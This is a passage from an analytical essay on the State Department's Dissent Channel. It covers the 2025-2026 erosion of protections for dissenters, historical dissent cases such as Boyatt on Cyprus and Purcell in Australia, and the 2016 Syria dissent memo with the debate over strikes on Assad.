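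A separate rule bars performance evaluations from referring negatively to an employee's use of the channel, and bars supervisors from marking someone down for the judgments in a dissent message. An employee who finds such comments in an evaluation can file a grievance.

This rule protects the message better than the arguments that preceded it. The officer had to argue her case to her supervisors before using the channel, and those supervisors also evaluate her. One of them could call her stubborn or slow to accept guidance, citing only those earlier arguments. *Post Organization* repeats the 1971 promise that staff may dissent without penalty, but that passage doesn't specifically ban using the dispute in an evaluation. It also encourages staff to settle their differences within the embassy.

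The risk grew in 2025, when the department made "fidelity" to the Trump administration's policy goals a criterion for promotion, according to Government Executive's *State Department board’s ability to challenge firings undercut by DOJ* (2026). The new criterion does not repeal the protection for dissent messages, but a supervisor could give an officer a low mark for fidelity without mentioning her message, and she would then have to show that the message was the real reason.

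The department also promises secrecy. Nobody may reveal an author's identity or the contents of a message outside the authorized distribution, and the inspector general investigates reported breaches. Anyone who breaks this rule faces the same range of penalties as someone who retaliates. The 1998 wording has no exception for authors, so the officer would probably break the rule if she gave her message to a reporter. The secrecy can last for decades. Berndt and Holzer report that the department's retired dissent files remain classified, apart from many older messages declassified in 2018.

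### The grievance route in 2026

Until recently, the strongest protection for a Foreign Service dissenter was probably the right to take a grievance to a body outside the chain of command. Congress created the Foreign Service Grievance Board in 1980 to hear claims by Foreign Service members that the department had deprived them of a right or benefit. The statute, as published on the government's govinfo site, requires the board to decide cases "expeditiously" and give its reasons. The board could reverse disciplinary measures and reinstate people, but either side could usually challenge its decisions in federal court.

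Half of the board's 20 seats fell vacant on October 1, 2025, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio had not made the required appointments, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Foreign Service Grievance Board Vacancies* (2026). The board's chairman said new cases had almost tripled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) concluded that the board's power to make final decisions violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. It reasoned that the board exercised executive power without supervision by an official answerable to the president. The Secretary appoints the members but can remove them only for specified causes. Under the opinion, the board may still hear grievances, but the Secretary makes the final decision.

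Deputy Secretary Christopher Landau defended this as a matter of accountability, arguing that the president and the Secretary must have the last word on disciplining people who represent the country abroad. AFSA (2026) replied that an independent review offers less protection if the department being challenged can overrule it. Daniel Crowley, a lawyer quoted by Government Executive, said the board's job was to check whether the department had enough evidence, and that the department would now fire people even when it could not prove its case.

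Landau's argument is stronger for ordinary misconduct than for dissent. If a supervisor punished our officer for her message about the vehicles, the Secretary whose policy she had criticized could make the final decision on her grievance. The Secretary might decide fairly, but the officer would have little reason to expect that.

It is not yet clear how the department will apply the opinion. The remaining members' terms were due to end on October 1, which would have left the board unable to work. The next day, Heckman (2026) reported new appointments in *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*. Civil Service employees, who can also use the Dissent Channel, appeal mainly to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In July 2026, new federal regulations significantly reduced that board's role too.

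### The Open Forum's uncertain status

Under the 1998 rules, the Open Forum's chair receives every dissent message and clears every reply, and can refuse to clear a reply that does not comply with the regulations. The chair also monitors whether the department is following the procedure and hears about reports of reprisal. These duties do not include ruling on the policy itself. Of the five recipients, only the chair is assigned to check how the others treat a dissent.

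The chair was never fully independent. In 2008 the State Department's website listed the Open Forum under the Policy Planning Staff, the office whose handling of dissent it was supposed to monitor. The Open Forum was still active in 2023, when Berndt and Holzer mentioned its recent event on the Holocaust.

On April 8, 2025, the department replaced the Open Forum's description in the manual with a note that the section was "currently under review." The note was still there in May 2026, but it does not mean that the department has abolished the Open Forum. In the State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State (S)* (2025), the same note appears for the Policy Planning Staff and most other offices in the chapter. It also appears for the Grievance Board, which went on receiving cases.

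Even so, the department has withdrawn the chapter's description of the Open Forum's duties, and it is unclear whether a Forum chair still clears replies. If nobody does, the Policy Planning Staff now handles dissents without the one regular check that the 1998 rules placed on it.

### What the rules do not provide

The officer cannot appeal a poor reply. She could write again, as the diplomats in Dhaka did in 1971, but her second message would go to the same office. Unlike some technical agencies, the department has no independent panel to decide which side is right.

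The department also has no duty to change the policy, even if its reply concedes some of the dissenter's points. This is easier to defend, because voters can hold a president responsible for foreign policy but not an embassy officer. An officer's right to be heard should therefore not include a right to decide the policy. The department could still have a duty to explain why it rejected a dissent, and the requirement of a substantive reply comes close to one. But normally only the dissenter and a few officials see the reply, so few people can criticize a weak one.

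Hiding the author's name from the recipients might encourage a junior officer who fears for her career to dissent. But it would also make it harder for officials to judge what she was in a position to know, or to call her in to discuss it. In a small embassy, the contents would often identify her anyway.

Finally, the channel has no clear basis in statute. The 1998 edition cites only laws giving the Secretary general authority to manage the department, so a Secretary could probably rewrite or abolish the channel without asking Congress. The department has been changing other parts of the manual quickly. By the fall of 2026, AFSA had counted 43 substantive changes to the volume on personnel since early 2025, and said the department had not officially consulted it. None of the changes AFSA described were to 2 FAM 070, but it described only a selection.

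A statute would make the channel harder to abolish, but it might not preserve an independent check on the Secretary. Congress gave the Grievance Board the power to make final decisions by law, but the executive branch set that power aside with a legal opinion.

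## 1973 to 2015: what dissenters got for using it

Few State Department employees have ever used the Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 dissent messages from 1972 to 2017 in the department's retired files, or almost nine a year. At 2017 staffing levels, that is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees.

Use peaked in 1977, Jimmy Carter's first year as president. Bird counts 28 messages that year, The Foreign Service Journal 30, and Berndt and Holzer 33, but all of them call it the record. Employees sent 75 messages in Carter's four years, almost as many as the 84 sent in the twelve years of Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. In November 1984, Bird found only three so far that year. From 1994 to 2010, the Journal's yearly totals ranged from one to 14 and averaged about six. Its figures and the total of 404 imply about eleven a year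 in the remaining years since 1991, so use probably recovered somewhat after 2010.

The number of messages fell partly because the rules became narrower. About 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general topics such as housing allowances, which the 1998 rules excluded. Part of the 1977 peak came from one officer, Arthur Purcell, who reported on labor affairs from Australia and sent as many as a dozen messages that year. Without his, the year's total would still have been about twice the long-run average.

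### Fear, futility or success

In 1984 Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service's personnel system, told Bird that the decline might represent "the success of the system." He argued that diplomats aired their disagreements in the papers and meetings before a decision, so they seldom needed a special channel. Some officers agreed. One described getting a blocked cable out by sending it to his ambassador as a memo, knowing the ambassador would want to send it to Washington under his own name.

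What dissenters got for using the channel depended heavily on the ambassador. Thomas Boyatt, an ambassador in two countries, let cables leave his embassies even when he disagreed with them, and added a paragraph with his own view. Phil Kaplan, a senior member of the Policy Planning Staff, thought an embassy should send only one assessment.

John Reinertson, who chaired the Open Forum until the summer of 1984, blamed fear, which he called "fairly pervasive" under Reagan. Others thought the channel was useless. An officer in the Far East bureau called it "a crock," and a working group within the Open Forum charged that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary ever saw the messages. When Reinertson wrote to the Secretary that the reply to a dissent about sanctions on Poland was inadequate, the Policy Planning Staff, which had drafted the reply, complained that he had gone around its director.

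The Carter years are evidence against Atherton's explanation. If people used the channel only when ordinary argument failed, an administration that welcomed disagreement should have received fewer messages, but Carter's received far more. Fear and futility explain the increase better, because both should ease when leaders seem willing to listen. But Carter's new policies may also have given diplomats more to argue about, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Fear and futility are also hard to separate, because an officer who expects a message to achieve nothing has no reason to take even a small risk by sending it.

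### Thomas Boyatt and Cyprus

Cyprus had a Greek majority of about 80 percent and a Turkish minority, and both Greece and Turkey were American allies in NATO. In early 1974 Boyatt, the State Department's director of Cypriot affairs, became convinced that the military junta in Athens was planning to overthrow the island's president, Archbishop Makarios, and that Turkey would respond by invading.

In the oral history *Ambassador Thomas D. Boyatt* (1998), Boyatt says he spent months trying to get one instruction sent to the embassy in Athens. He wanted the ambassador, Henry Tasca, to tell General Dimitrios Ioannidis, who controlled the junta, that the United States strongly opposed a coup. Boyatt's superiors refused to approve the cable until he weakened it, and Tasca then objected to the weaker version. In July the embassy finally delivered a message, but a subordinate gave it to a Greek Orthodox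 bishop said to know people in the military. Greek officers overthrew Makarios on July 15, and Turkish troops landed soon afterwards.

Boyatt wrote his dissent memorandum on August 9, after Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, had asked for views on the crisis, including dissenting ones. The State Department's *Critique of the Substantive Handling of the Cyprus Crisis* (1974) contains the memorandum and the reply. Boyatt argued that a strong warning to Ioannidis would have prevented the crisis, though he admitted nobody could prove it. He also warned that dividing the island would give Greece and Turkey a permanent frontier to fight over. He recommended a trade in which Turkey would withdraw most of its troops and the Turkish Cypriots would govern themselves within a federation, which he said would take "maximum pressure on Turkey." Five days after he wrote the memorandum, Turkish forces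 advanced again and ended up holding about a third of the island.

Samuel Lewis of the Policy Planning Staff replied on December 9, four months after the memorandum, with the agreement of the European bureau, which was responsible for Cyprus. He apologized for the delay, set out Boyatt's argument point by point and answered it. He wrote that a warning might have made Ioannidis back down, but might also have left the United States caught between a furious Turkey and a more entrenched junta, with its bases in both countries at risk. He saw no basic disagreement about what to do next. But he did not explain why the embassy had failed to deliver the department's own warning to Ioannidis, the part of the dispute that an investigator could have settled.

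This was a serious answer, and some accounts understate it. Bird wrote that Boyatt received only an acknowledgment. *The Wisdom of Indifference* (Rigby-Thompson, 2021), a history thesis on the crisis, says that Kissinger never responded. He didn't respond personally, but his staff responded for him.

By then Kissinger had removed Boyatt as director of Cypriot affairs, soon after Boyatt sent the memorandum. Gurman, in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), treats the removal as punishment for the dissent, and the timing supports that view. But Boyatt was not sure that Kissinger ever saw the memorandum, and he had also spent half a year fighting his superiors, two ambassadors, the CIA and the Defense Department. Those fights may have been enough to get him removed.

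Boyatt's career recovered. The director general of the Foreign Service gave him a place at the Senior Seminar, a prestigious year of training, and an assistant secretary he had fought with wrote him an excellent evaluation. He later became second in command at the embassy in Chile and then ambassador to Upper Volta and Colombia. He credited the "old boy network" for his recovery. Almost 30 years after the crisis, Kissinger told retired diplomats at a lunch that the memorandum had been "prescient."

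Boyatt was right about the coup and the invasion but less right about partition. He doubted that Turkey could take much more land without a war with Greece, but Turkey did so within the week. Rigby-Thompson points out that both countries stayed in NATO and that no further Cyprus crisis followed. She argues that Kissinger's restraint served American interests, though largely by luck, because it came from a lack of interest in the island. Her judgment doesn't cover the harm to people in Cyprus, where the fighting killed thousands and drove many others from their homes.

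### Kissinger and the House committee

In 1975 a House intelligence committee chaired by Otis Pike of New York investigated the Cyprus crisis and subpoenaed Boyatt's memorandum. Kissinger refused to hand it over. He wrote that diplomats would not give candid advice unless they knew it would stay private, and he alluded to the McCarthy years, when Congress had used diplomats' views against them.

The department also restricted Boyatt's testimony. An order of September 22, 1975 barred him from disclosing the options that officials had considered or recommended to their superiors, and it required department monitors to attend. Boyatt (2011), in *What If I Disagree?*, recalled the hearings as harrowing. He could not afford a lawyer, and the department gave him no help beyond instructions by telephone.

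Kissinger first offered the committee a summary. When Pike objected, he offered an "amalgamation," which would contain every word of the memorandum mixed with paragraphs from other documents, with no indication of who had written what. Pike replied that the department could just as well satisfy the subpoena by sending a dictionary, and that members would be unable to tell whether an opinion came from "the doorman or the ambassador." The committee still voted eight to five to accept the amalgamation. Gurman thinks many people wanted to end the bitterness of Watergate and saw this as a small concession.

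Kissinger's argument did not fit this case, though it was reasonable in general. The committee already knew who had written the memorandum and had questioned him in person, so hiding his name protected nobody. In a statement published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *On Dissent in Foreign Policy* (2023), Boyatt recalled Kissinger's claim that releasing the memorandum would expose its author to retribution. Boyatt thought that any retribution would come from the State Department itself, and that Kissinger wanted to suppress the memorandum because it had been right.

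The department released the memorandum only after more than 30 years and a lawsuit by the National Security Archive, a nonprofit group. Boyatt could have given it to Congress or the press. He told POGO that he stood by his choice not to, because a leak would have turned managers against his dissent and later ones. But he also wrote that the decision had haunted him.

### Arthur Purcell in Australia

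Purcell's dispute with his embassy began as a disagreement over facts in July 1976, when he told Ambassador James Hargrove and his senior staff that Australia's new government was handling labor relations poorly and that Communists did not control the trade unions. His colleagues disputed this. Australia's governor-general had dismissed the previous Labor government eight months earlier, and some in that party had hinted they might close an American listening post at Pine Gap.

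In January 1977 Purcell submitted his annual labor report. Bird says that Hargrove held it for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it "tendentious." The embassy also wrote a rival report, which was unusual. When the embassy refused to forward his reporting, Purcell began sending it through the Dissent Channel. Some of these messages were reports on strikes and industrial unrest, which he would normally have sent as routine cables.

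That spring Purcell received the lowest performance rating of his career. After a single meeting, Hargrove's successor, Philip Alston, asked Washington to transfer him. According to Purcell, Alston told him he had little chance of winning a fight against an ambassador. Purcell took early retirement at the end of 1977 but continued with a formal grievance.

In November 1978 a grievance board, a forerunner of the one that Congress established in 1980, ruled for him on almost every point. It found that his use of the channel was "entirely appropriate" and that the embassy had penalized him for it. An expert witness told the board that the three examples his supervisor had given of his poor judgment all showed good judgment. The board removed the bad ratings from his file. But it declined to put letters of reprimand in the ambassadors' files because the two men were not career officers and had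 no such files. Alston stayed on as ambassador for more than two years.

The officer's career was already over when the ruling cleared the record. Another officer, H. Allen "Tex" Harris, had a similar experience in the same period. He reported on human rights in Argentina and used the channel after his reports angered his ambassador. He received extremely poor ratings and, by 1984, had not been promoted since. AFSA gave him an award for dissent that year and later named another award after him. Bird adds that the board handled at least two more cases of interference with the channel in 1979 and 1980.

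### The two officers in Dublin

In 1994 two officers at the American embassy in Ireland used the channel to argue that the leader of Sinn Féin, the party tied to the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), should not get a US visa until the IRA had disarmed. The ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, favored the visa and retaliated against them, according to POGO. The inspector general upheld their complaints, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher formally reprimanded Smith, who kept her job. POGO dates the finding to 1995 but also says it came more than two years after the dissent, which would put it in 1996, when the *New York Times* reported it.

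The reprimand was more than Purcell's ambassadors had received. By reprimanding an ambassador from outside the career service, Christopher also undercut the earlier board's reasoning. But a reprimand was the mildest penalty in the rules, and it meant little to someone who did not depend on promotion. Smith, a sister of President John F. Kennedy and Senator Ted Kennedy, was a political appointee, as were Hargrove, Alston and the ambassador in Argentina. Unlike the dissenters in their embassies, none of these ambassadors needed good evaluations to keep a career.

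The department never published the inspector general's report on Dublin. The inspector general's office does not record whether a retaliation complaint involves the Dissent Channel, so nobody can say how often it has confirmed such complaints. It told POGO in 2020 that the two most recent, from 2014 and 2015, were unsubstantiated.

### How the promotion rules discourage dissent

Foreign Service officers must win promotion or leave, so a supervisor can end a dissenter's career without firing them or mentioning the dissent. A lukewarm evaluation or a weak assignment may be enough. Good assignments lead to promotion, and officers describe the assignment process as opaque. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who retired in 2015, wrote that this leaves a lot of room for "stealthy retaliation." He once advised a colleague not to use the channel unless "this is the issue of her career."

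The department publishes nothing that would show whether Civil Service employees, who do not face the same rule, use the channel more readily. Jonathan Finer, former chief of staff to Secretary of State John Kerry, told POGO that promotions and appointments were "the only things that matter" in changing a culture that discourages dissent.

Boyatt is more hopeful. He writes that most winners of AFSA's awards for dissent have reached the senior ranks, and that they become ambassadors more often than their colleagues. But judges give awards to people the profession admires, and many winners argued their case through ordinary channels without sending a dissent message. Boyatt was more guarded in The Foreign Service Journal (2016), writing that some dissenters had prospered while others had "seen their careers wither."

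The same rules protected Boyatt and Purcell on paper, but Boyatt's friends seem to have done more for him than the rules did. He had been president of AFSA, worked in Washington and knew the people who decided assignments. It probably also helped that events proved him right within months. Purcell worked in Melbourne, and even the board that ruled for him remarked on his "somewhat 'angular' personality."

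### Did a dissent help end the war in Bosnia?

The Congressional Research Service names one message that appeared to affect policy, a leaked 1992 dissent about Bosnia. It says people have credited the message with helping to prompt the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in 1995, but it does not say who credits it or on what evidence.

In those three years, a new president took office, Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica, and NATO carried out a bombing campaign. Each of these explains the change in American policy more directly. Writing in the same 2011 issue as Boyatt, the diplomat Michael Uyehara counts five State Department employees who resigned in the early 1990s because the United States would not intervene. They would have had less reason to leave if they had thought dissenters were winning the argument inside the department. Boyatt himself lists the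 Clinton administration's treatment of dissent over the Balkans as an example of leaders coping badly when career diplomats are right.

The leak also complicates the claim, because any effect the message had may have come from press coverage rather than from anything the Secretary read. Berndt and Holzer want to show that the channel matters, but they mention the Balkan wars only as a common subject of messages in the 1990s. They may not have been free to say more.

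The message may still have helped by giving officials who favored intervention a better argument or showing them that they had allies. To establish that, someone would need to find its reasoning in the 1995 decisions or get testimony from the people who made them. On the published evidence, the dissenters were early to hold a view that later prevailed mostly for other reasons.

### Iraq and South Asia

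The invasion of Iraq in 2003 produced very little formal dissent. Keith Mines used the channel in 2003 or 2004, as did the three diplomats who resigned over the war, but none of them appears to have changed the policy. The Foreign Service Journal counts seven messages on all subjects in 2003 and six in 2004, about the average for the period, so the war had little visible effect on the totals.

Kopp contrasts the three resignations with the hundreds during the Vietnam years. He attributes the difference partly to the country's mood, since there was no protest movement on the scale of 1970's and no senior official resigned on principle. He also reports that about 40 percent of the Foreign Service volunteered to serve in Iraq or Afghanistan for 90 days or more between 2003 and 2012, though many had misgivings.

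Cassidy sent a dissent message about five years after the invasion, challenging the embassy's political strategy in Baghdad. He remembers hearing that officials had raised it at a National Security Council meeting but does not recall a formal reply. Much later, the Policy Planning Staff told him informally that his argument had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks."

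David Holmes had more success in early 2013. Holmes, who later testified in the first impeachment inquiry into President Donald Trump, objected to how the department divided responsibility for South Asia. A special representative handled Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Holmes argued that the overlapping lines of authority "hindered our diplomatic effectiveness." AFSA gave him an award and said his message had led the department's leaders to reassess their approach. Its president, Eric Rubin, said the message was so good it "went all the way to the secretary of state." The rules already require every dissent message to go to the Secretary, so Rubin's remark suggests that many do not get the Secretary's attention.

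Holmes's influence is plausible but hard to measure. POGO cites a press report that the Obama administration planned to dismantle the special representative's office. The Trump administration then abolished the position, faster than experts said the Obama administration had intended. Holmes may have started that process or added a good argument to one already under way. His proposal was also fairly easy to grant, because it concerned how the department organized its work and did not require a president to abandon a war.

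### Whether dissents change policy

Most of the other messages that had some effect were modest too. An officer in Panama wanted signs to warn American travelers about a dangerous stretch of the Pan American Highway, and the department put them up. In 1984 an officer in Geneva objected to an order to vote against all new spending by United Nations bodies. He pointed out that the order would force the United States to oppose even a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan. One assistant secretary supported him and another opposed him, and the dispute twice reached the department's top officials. They kept the order but allowed the ambassador to the UN to make exceptions.

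A dissent under Carter nearly changed a larger decision, the US vote to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the UN. Junior officers at the US mission there objected to the vote. Like the Geneva officer, they had help from someone senior. Donald McHenry disagreed with them but thought their argument deserved a hearing, so he helped them rewrite it. The new version persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, but officials from the powerful Far East bureau then pressed him until he changed his mind back. Bird learned this from people who took part.

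Cases like these are rare in the public record. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2017 that dissent messages "may rarely impact foreign policy," judging by the few that were public. Kopp thinks only a handful out of hundreds have had an effect.

Berndt and Holzer argue that this test is too narrow. Officials may adjust, delay or review a policy after reading a dissent, without reversing it. A message that fails may also influence how leaders think about the same problem years later. Berndt and Holzer say that recent dissents have also prompted new policies, but they cannot name the policies because the messages are classified.

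Their claim about smaller effects is believable, and the Geneva case supports it. Their claim about later thinking is much harder to check, because they call several old messages prescient, and a dissenter can be right without influencing anyone. An officer in Poland predicted martial law so shortly before it came that the department never replied. A 1978 message from Zaire argued that the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko could not reform and would fall "sooner or later." He fell in 1997, and any American officials who had turned against him by then had nineteen more years of evidence besides the message.

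Secrecy makes all of these judgments uncertain. The Congressional Research Service based its conclusion on fewer than ten of about 400 messages. People usually leak a dissent because it concerns a major, bitterly disputed policy, and presidents are least likely to give way on those. Successful dissents on small matters, such as a request for road signs, don't attract press coverage. The public record therefore probably makes the channel look less useful than it is, at least on small questions. Award citations have the opposite bias, because AFSA has good reason to choose dissents that turned out well.

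The evidence on reprisal has similar gaps. Purcell's treatment became known because he filed a grievance and won. No count includes officers who quietly accepted a poor assignment, or those who sent a message, received a polite reply and suffered no harm.

The older messages that the department declassified in 2018 are a fairer sample, because it released them for their age and not because they had caused a controversy. A researcher could read them alongside the replies and count how often the department conceded a point. But the newest date from the 1980s, so they don't show what dissent achieved over Bosnia or Iraq.

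## 2016: the Syria memo

In June 2016, 51 State Department employees signed a dissent memo on Syria. It is one of the few recent dissent messages that outsiders can read almost in full. Reporters had a draft at about the time the memo reached the department's leaders, so people could debate its merits while the policy was still in force.

### Obama's policy and the failing ceasefire

By 2016 Syria had been in a civil war for five years. President Bashar al-Assad's government, with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, was fighting many rebel groups, some of which the United States supported. The Islamic State, a jihadist group also known as ISIS or Da'esh, held much of the east. President Barack Obama had called for Assad's removal early in the war, but PBS reported that he had authorized strikes only on the Islamic State and other groups that Washington considered terrorist.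 In August 2013, after a sarin gas attack killed as many as 1,400 people, Obama vowed to bomb Assad's forces and then abruptly called off the strikes. He wanted to avoid another war in the Middle East, and his commanders kept asking what would happen if Assad fell.

That left diplomacy, and in February 2016 the United States and Russia negotiated a partial ceasefire, officially called a "cessation of hostilities." Assad's forces kept bombing cities and blocking aid convoys, and in June he vowed to retake "every inch" of the country.

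### Who signed and what they wanted

Almost all the signers were midlevel officials who had worked on Syria during the war, according to Landler (2016) in the *New York Times*'s first report, *51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes against Assad in Syria*. They ranged from a desk officer in Washington to a former deputy to the ambassador in Damascus. A small group wrote the first version in secret before telling their bosses, according to *Obama, despite dissent on Syria, not shifting toward strikes on Assad* (2016), a Reuters report in The Himalayan Times. Robert Ford, a former ambassador to Syria who had resigned in 2014 over the same policy, told Voice of America that so many signatures were highly unusual (Dockins and Fatzick, 2016, *Internal US Memo Critical of Syria Policy Draws 50-plus Signatures*).

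The signers wanted the United States to use missiles and aircraft against Assad's forces when they egregiously violated the ceasefire. If Syrian helicopters dropped barrel bombs on a market, for example, American missiles might destroy helicopters at their base. The draft, the State Department's *State Dept Dissent Memo* (2016), argues that Assad would not compromise while he was winning and faced no consequences for breaking the truce. Strikes would impose consequences, and Kerry could then lead a single, disciplined negotiation, modeled on the recent nuclear talks with Iran, to produce a transitional government.

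The signers expected other benefits too. They thought help from Syria's Sunni Arabs was essential against the Islamic State. Sunni Arabs saw Assad as the worse enemy, so protecting them from his air force would win allies. Fewer bombs would also mean fewer refugees, at a time when the refugee crisis was straining Europe. And with more than 400,000 people dead, the signers called the moral case for acting "evident and unquestionable."

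The signers conceded that military action was "not a panacea," that Assad might withstand the strikes and that relations with Russia could get significantly worse. They denied wanting "a slippery slope that ends in a military confrontation with Russia." They mainly responded to these risks by arguing that the existing policy was failing and would continue to fail.

Press accounts differed on whether the signers also wanted Assad gone. CNN (2016) reported that they urged regime change. Ford, writing for the Middle East Institute, replied that the memo left Assad's future for Syrians to negotiate. Ford's reading fits the draft's detailed recommendations better. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the signers wanted a transitional body with "full executive powers," which would have left Assad with little or no power.

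Nobody in this dispute alleged wrongdoing by an American official. The signers accused Assad of atrocities, which the White House did not deny, but they did not claim that Obama had broken a law, hidden facts or wasted money, so an inspector general would have had nothing to investigate. If anything, the legal doubts were about the bombing they proposed. The two sides disagreed about how Assad and Russia would react to American bombing, and about how much risk the United States should accept to save Syrian lives. Informed people took both sides, so the memo would also have fallen well short of the standard for gross mismanagement in White's case.

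### The leak and the response

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the memo on June 16, 2016, and the *New York Times* followed the same day. A State Department official gave the *Times* a draft on condition that it not publish the signers' names, according to the paper's introduction to *State Department Draft Dissent Memo on Syria* (2016). The draft was marked "sensitive but unclassified," but the department classified the final version.

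Kerry, who had himself pressed Obama for tougher action, told reporters in Copenhagen that the memo was "an important statement" and that he respected the process. His spokesman, John Kirby, promised there would be no reprisals. On June 21 Kerry met about ten of the signers, according to *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented on Syria policy* (Lee, 2016). Dvorak and Dorman (2016), in the *Foreign Service Journal*, put the number at eight and wondered how the *Times* had details of the private meeting the same day.

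Accounts of what Kerry thought of the memo also vary. According to DW's *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented with Obama on Syria* (2016), Kerry reportedly called it "very good", and the meeting lasted about half an hour. Jeremy Shapiro, a former State Department official, wrote that Kerry had apparently told the dissenters that their proposals were not fully thought through, though Kerry may well have said both.

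The White House responded politely but did not change its position. A spokeswoman said Obama was open to a "robust discussion." His press secretary, Josh Earnest, said Obama was unlikely to meet the signers, and reminded reporters how the last war to remove the leader of a Muslim country had turned out, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House unsure if U.S. can sic troops on Assad*. One senior official told Reuters that high-level consideration would depend on whether the proposals fitted the administration's view that there was "no military solution to the conflict." The White House treated this view as a reason not to strike. The signers had used nearly the same words, but they wanted strikes to convince Assad that he could not win by force.

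Republicans immediately used the memo against Obama's Syria policy. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that even Obama's own State Department thought the policy was failing. POGO notes that the department reportedly gave Congress the text with the 51 names removed. This was more sensible than the "amalgamation" that Kissinger gave the Pike committee in 1975. Congress could weigh the argument without learning whose careers to help or harm. But it had no assurance of getting the next dissent memo, and in April 2017 the Congressional Research Service still listed access to dissent messages as an open question.

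Obama did not change his policy. That September, Kerry negotiated another ceasefire with Russia, but it collapsed within days. Assad's forces retook the rebel-held part of Aleppo in December.

### The case for and against the strikes

Earnest had given three reasons for not attacking Assad's forces: strikes might kill civilians, he was not sure what legal authority the president would have, and the idea seemed "like a slippery slope" (quoted in Defense One, 2016).

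The last of these drew the most argument. Simon and Stevenson (2016), both former members of Obama's National Security Council staff, thought it virtually certain that Assad would answer limited strikes by escalating, and that Russia, Iran and Hezbollah would come to his rescue. Washington, they argued, would then have to either back down and look feckless or fight a proxy war to finish off the regime. Shapiro (2016) wrote in *Speaking Nonsense to Power* that each time the United States and its allies had put more pressure on Assad since 2011, Russia and Iran had matched it, because they also wanted to negotiate from strength. Russia had sent its own forces in 2015 because it feared Assad was about to fall.

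The signers replied that they wanted a credible threat and a few targeted strikes, not a campaign to overthrow anyone. Ford compared the plan to NATO's bombing in Bosnia, which helped the American envoy Richard Holbrooke bring the Serbs to terms. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because Russia had no air force fighting for the Bosnian Serbs, as it did for Assad. Ford told Business Insider, in *Former US ambassador to Syria*, that Russia would "counter-escalate" and that military action was not his first choice. The Nation's *The Diplomats' Revolt on Syria* noted that the signers had no answer to what the United States should do if Russia did so. This was the biggest gap in their case, because a threat to strike again after every violation commits a government to more strikes if the first ones fail, and the signers did not say where they would stop.

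The signers had little or no legal argument for attacking Assad's government. Congress had authorized force in 2001 against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and the administration had already stretched that law to cover the Islamic State. The law could hardly be stretched to cover Assad, who was the Islamic State's enemy. Under the UN Charter, a country may use force in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, which Russia could veto. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, discussed the question in *Would Airstrikes Against Assad be Lawful and Effective?*. Dissenters who recommend attacking another state don't need to write a legal brief, but they should at least tell the Secretary that the legal problem exists.

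The signers also did not address what would follow if Assad fell. Vice President Joe Biden complained that none of their recommendations explained "how to do what they're talking about." The signers could fairly answer that they wanted a negotiated transition, not a collapse, but a government that starts bombing cannot control which one results.

Joseph Cassidy, the retired diplomat who had sent his own dissent over Iraq, made a more sympathetic version of this objection. He had worked on Syria at the National Security Council in 2011 and 2012, and he agreed that American negotiators lacked leverage and that peace was impossible while Assad held on. In *Are Obama's Syria Dissenters Right?* (2016), he argued that the signers' near-term goal, a ceasefire with Assad still in power, was too dismal to justify a war, and that their larger goal, ending the conflict for good, would take generations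 of nation-building. He wanted the United States to start training Syrian refugees as teachers, police officers and local administrators before any transition. He suspected that the signers knew all this and left it out because it would have made their proposal even harder for skeptical readers to accept. He also acknowledged that nobody can make a full case for war in three and a half pages.

### What later events do and do not show

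President Donald Trump later did some of what the signers had recommended. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. In April 2018, after a chemical attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to chemical weapons. Russia denounced both strikes but did not retaliate with force. After the first, it announced that it was suspending an agreement meant to prevent collisions between Russian and American aircraft.

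This is evidence against the claim that any strike on Assad would start an uncontrollable escalation. It is also some evidence against the signers' argument, because Assad did not become more willing to negotiate. His forces used chemical weapons again within a year of the first strike, and they retook the southwest of the country in the months after the second.

But neither strike tested the plan in the memo. Trump was punishing the use of chemical weapons, while the signers wanted to punish all ceasefire violations, including ordinary bombing, and to follow up immediately with a major diplomatic effort. Trump's strikes were brief and isolated, and no such effort followed. Assad was also in a stronger position by then, having retaken Aleppo. A longer series of strikes in 2016 might have worked better, or might have provoked the Russian response that Trump's two short ones did not. The signers'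 proposal most resembles an option for 2013 that Mona Yacoubian considered in a study for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum: limited strikes followed immediately by intensive diplomacy. That was before Russian forces arrived, so even if the option would have worked in 2013, that wouldn't show it would have worked in 2016.

The strikes did not settle the legal question either. In 2018, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the president could order that year's attack without congressional approval because the attack served important national interests and was limited in scope. That reasoning might have covered a single strike in 2016, but it would have become harder to apply with each additional strike. The opinion did not address international law.

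The signers' predictions about the Islamic State had mixed results. Ford, explaining their argument in a passage Just Security carried, correctly forecast that by 2018 the group might have lost the cities of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor but would survive as an insurgency. The signers had also called the prospects for taking back its territory "bleak" without the Sunni Arabs whom Assad was bombing, and doubted that Kurdish fighters could hold land far outside Kurdish areas. A Kurdish-led force that included many Arabs captured Raqqa in 2017 and the last of the group's Syrian territory in 2019, without any American campaign to protect the opposition from Assad.

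Assad fell on December 8, 2024, when rebels took Damascus less than two weeks after starting an offensive in the north, and he fled to Russia. Shapiro had believed Assad's statement that he would die in Syria, and Simon and Stevenson had also expected him to fight to the end, so the critics were wrong on this point. But Assad never negotiated the transition that the signers thought military pressure would produce. By the time he fell, Russia had spent nearly three years fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, so his protectors could no longer help him as they had in 2016.

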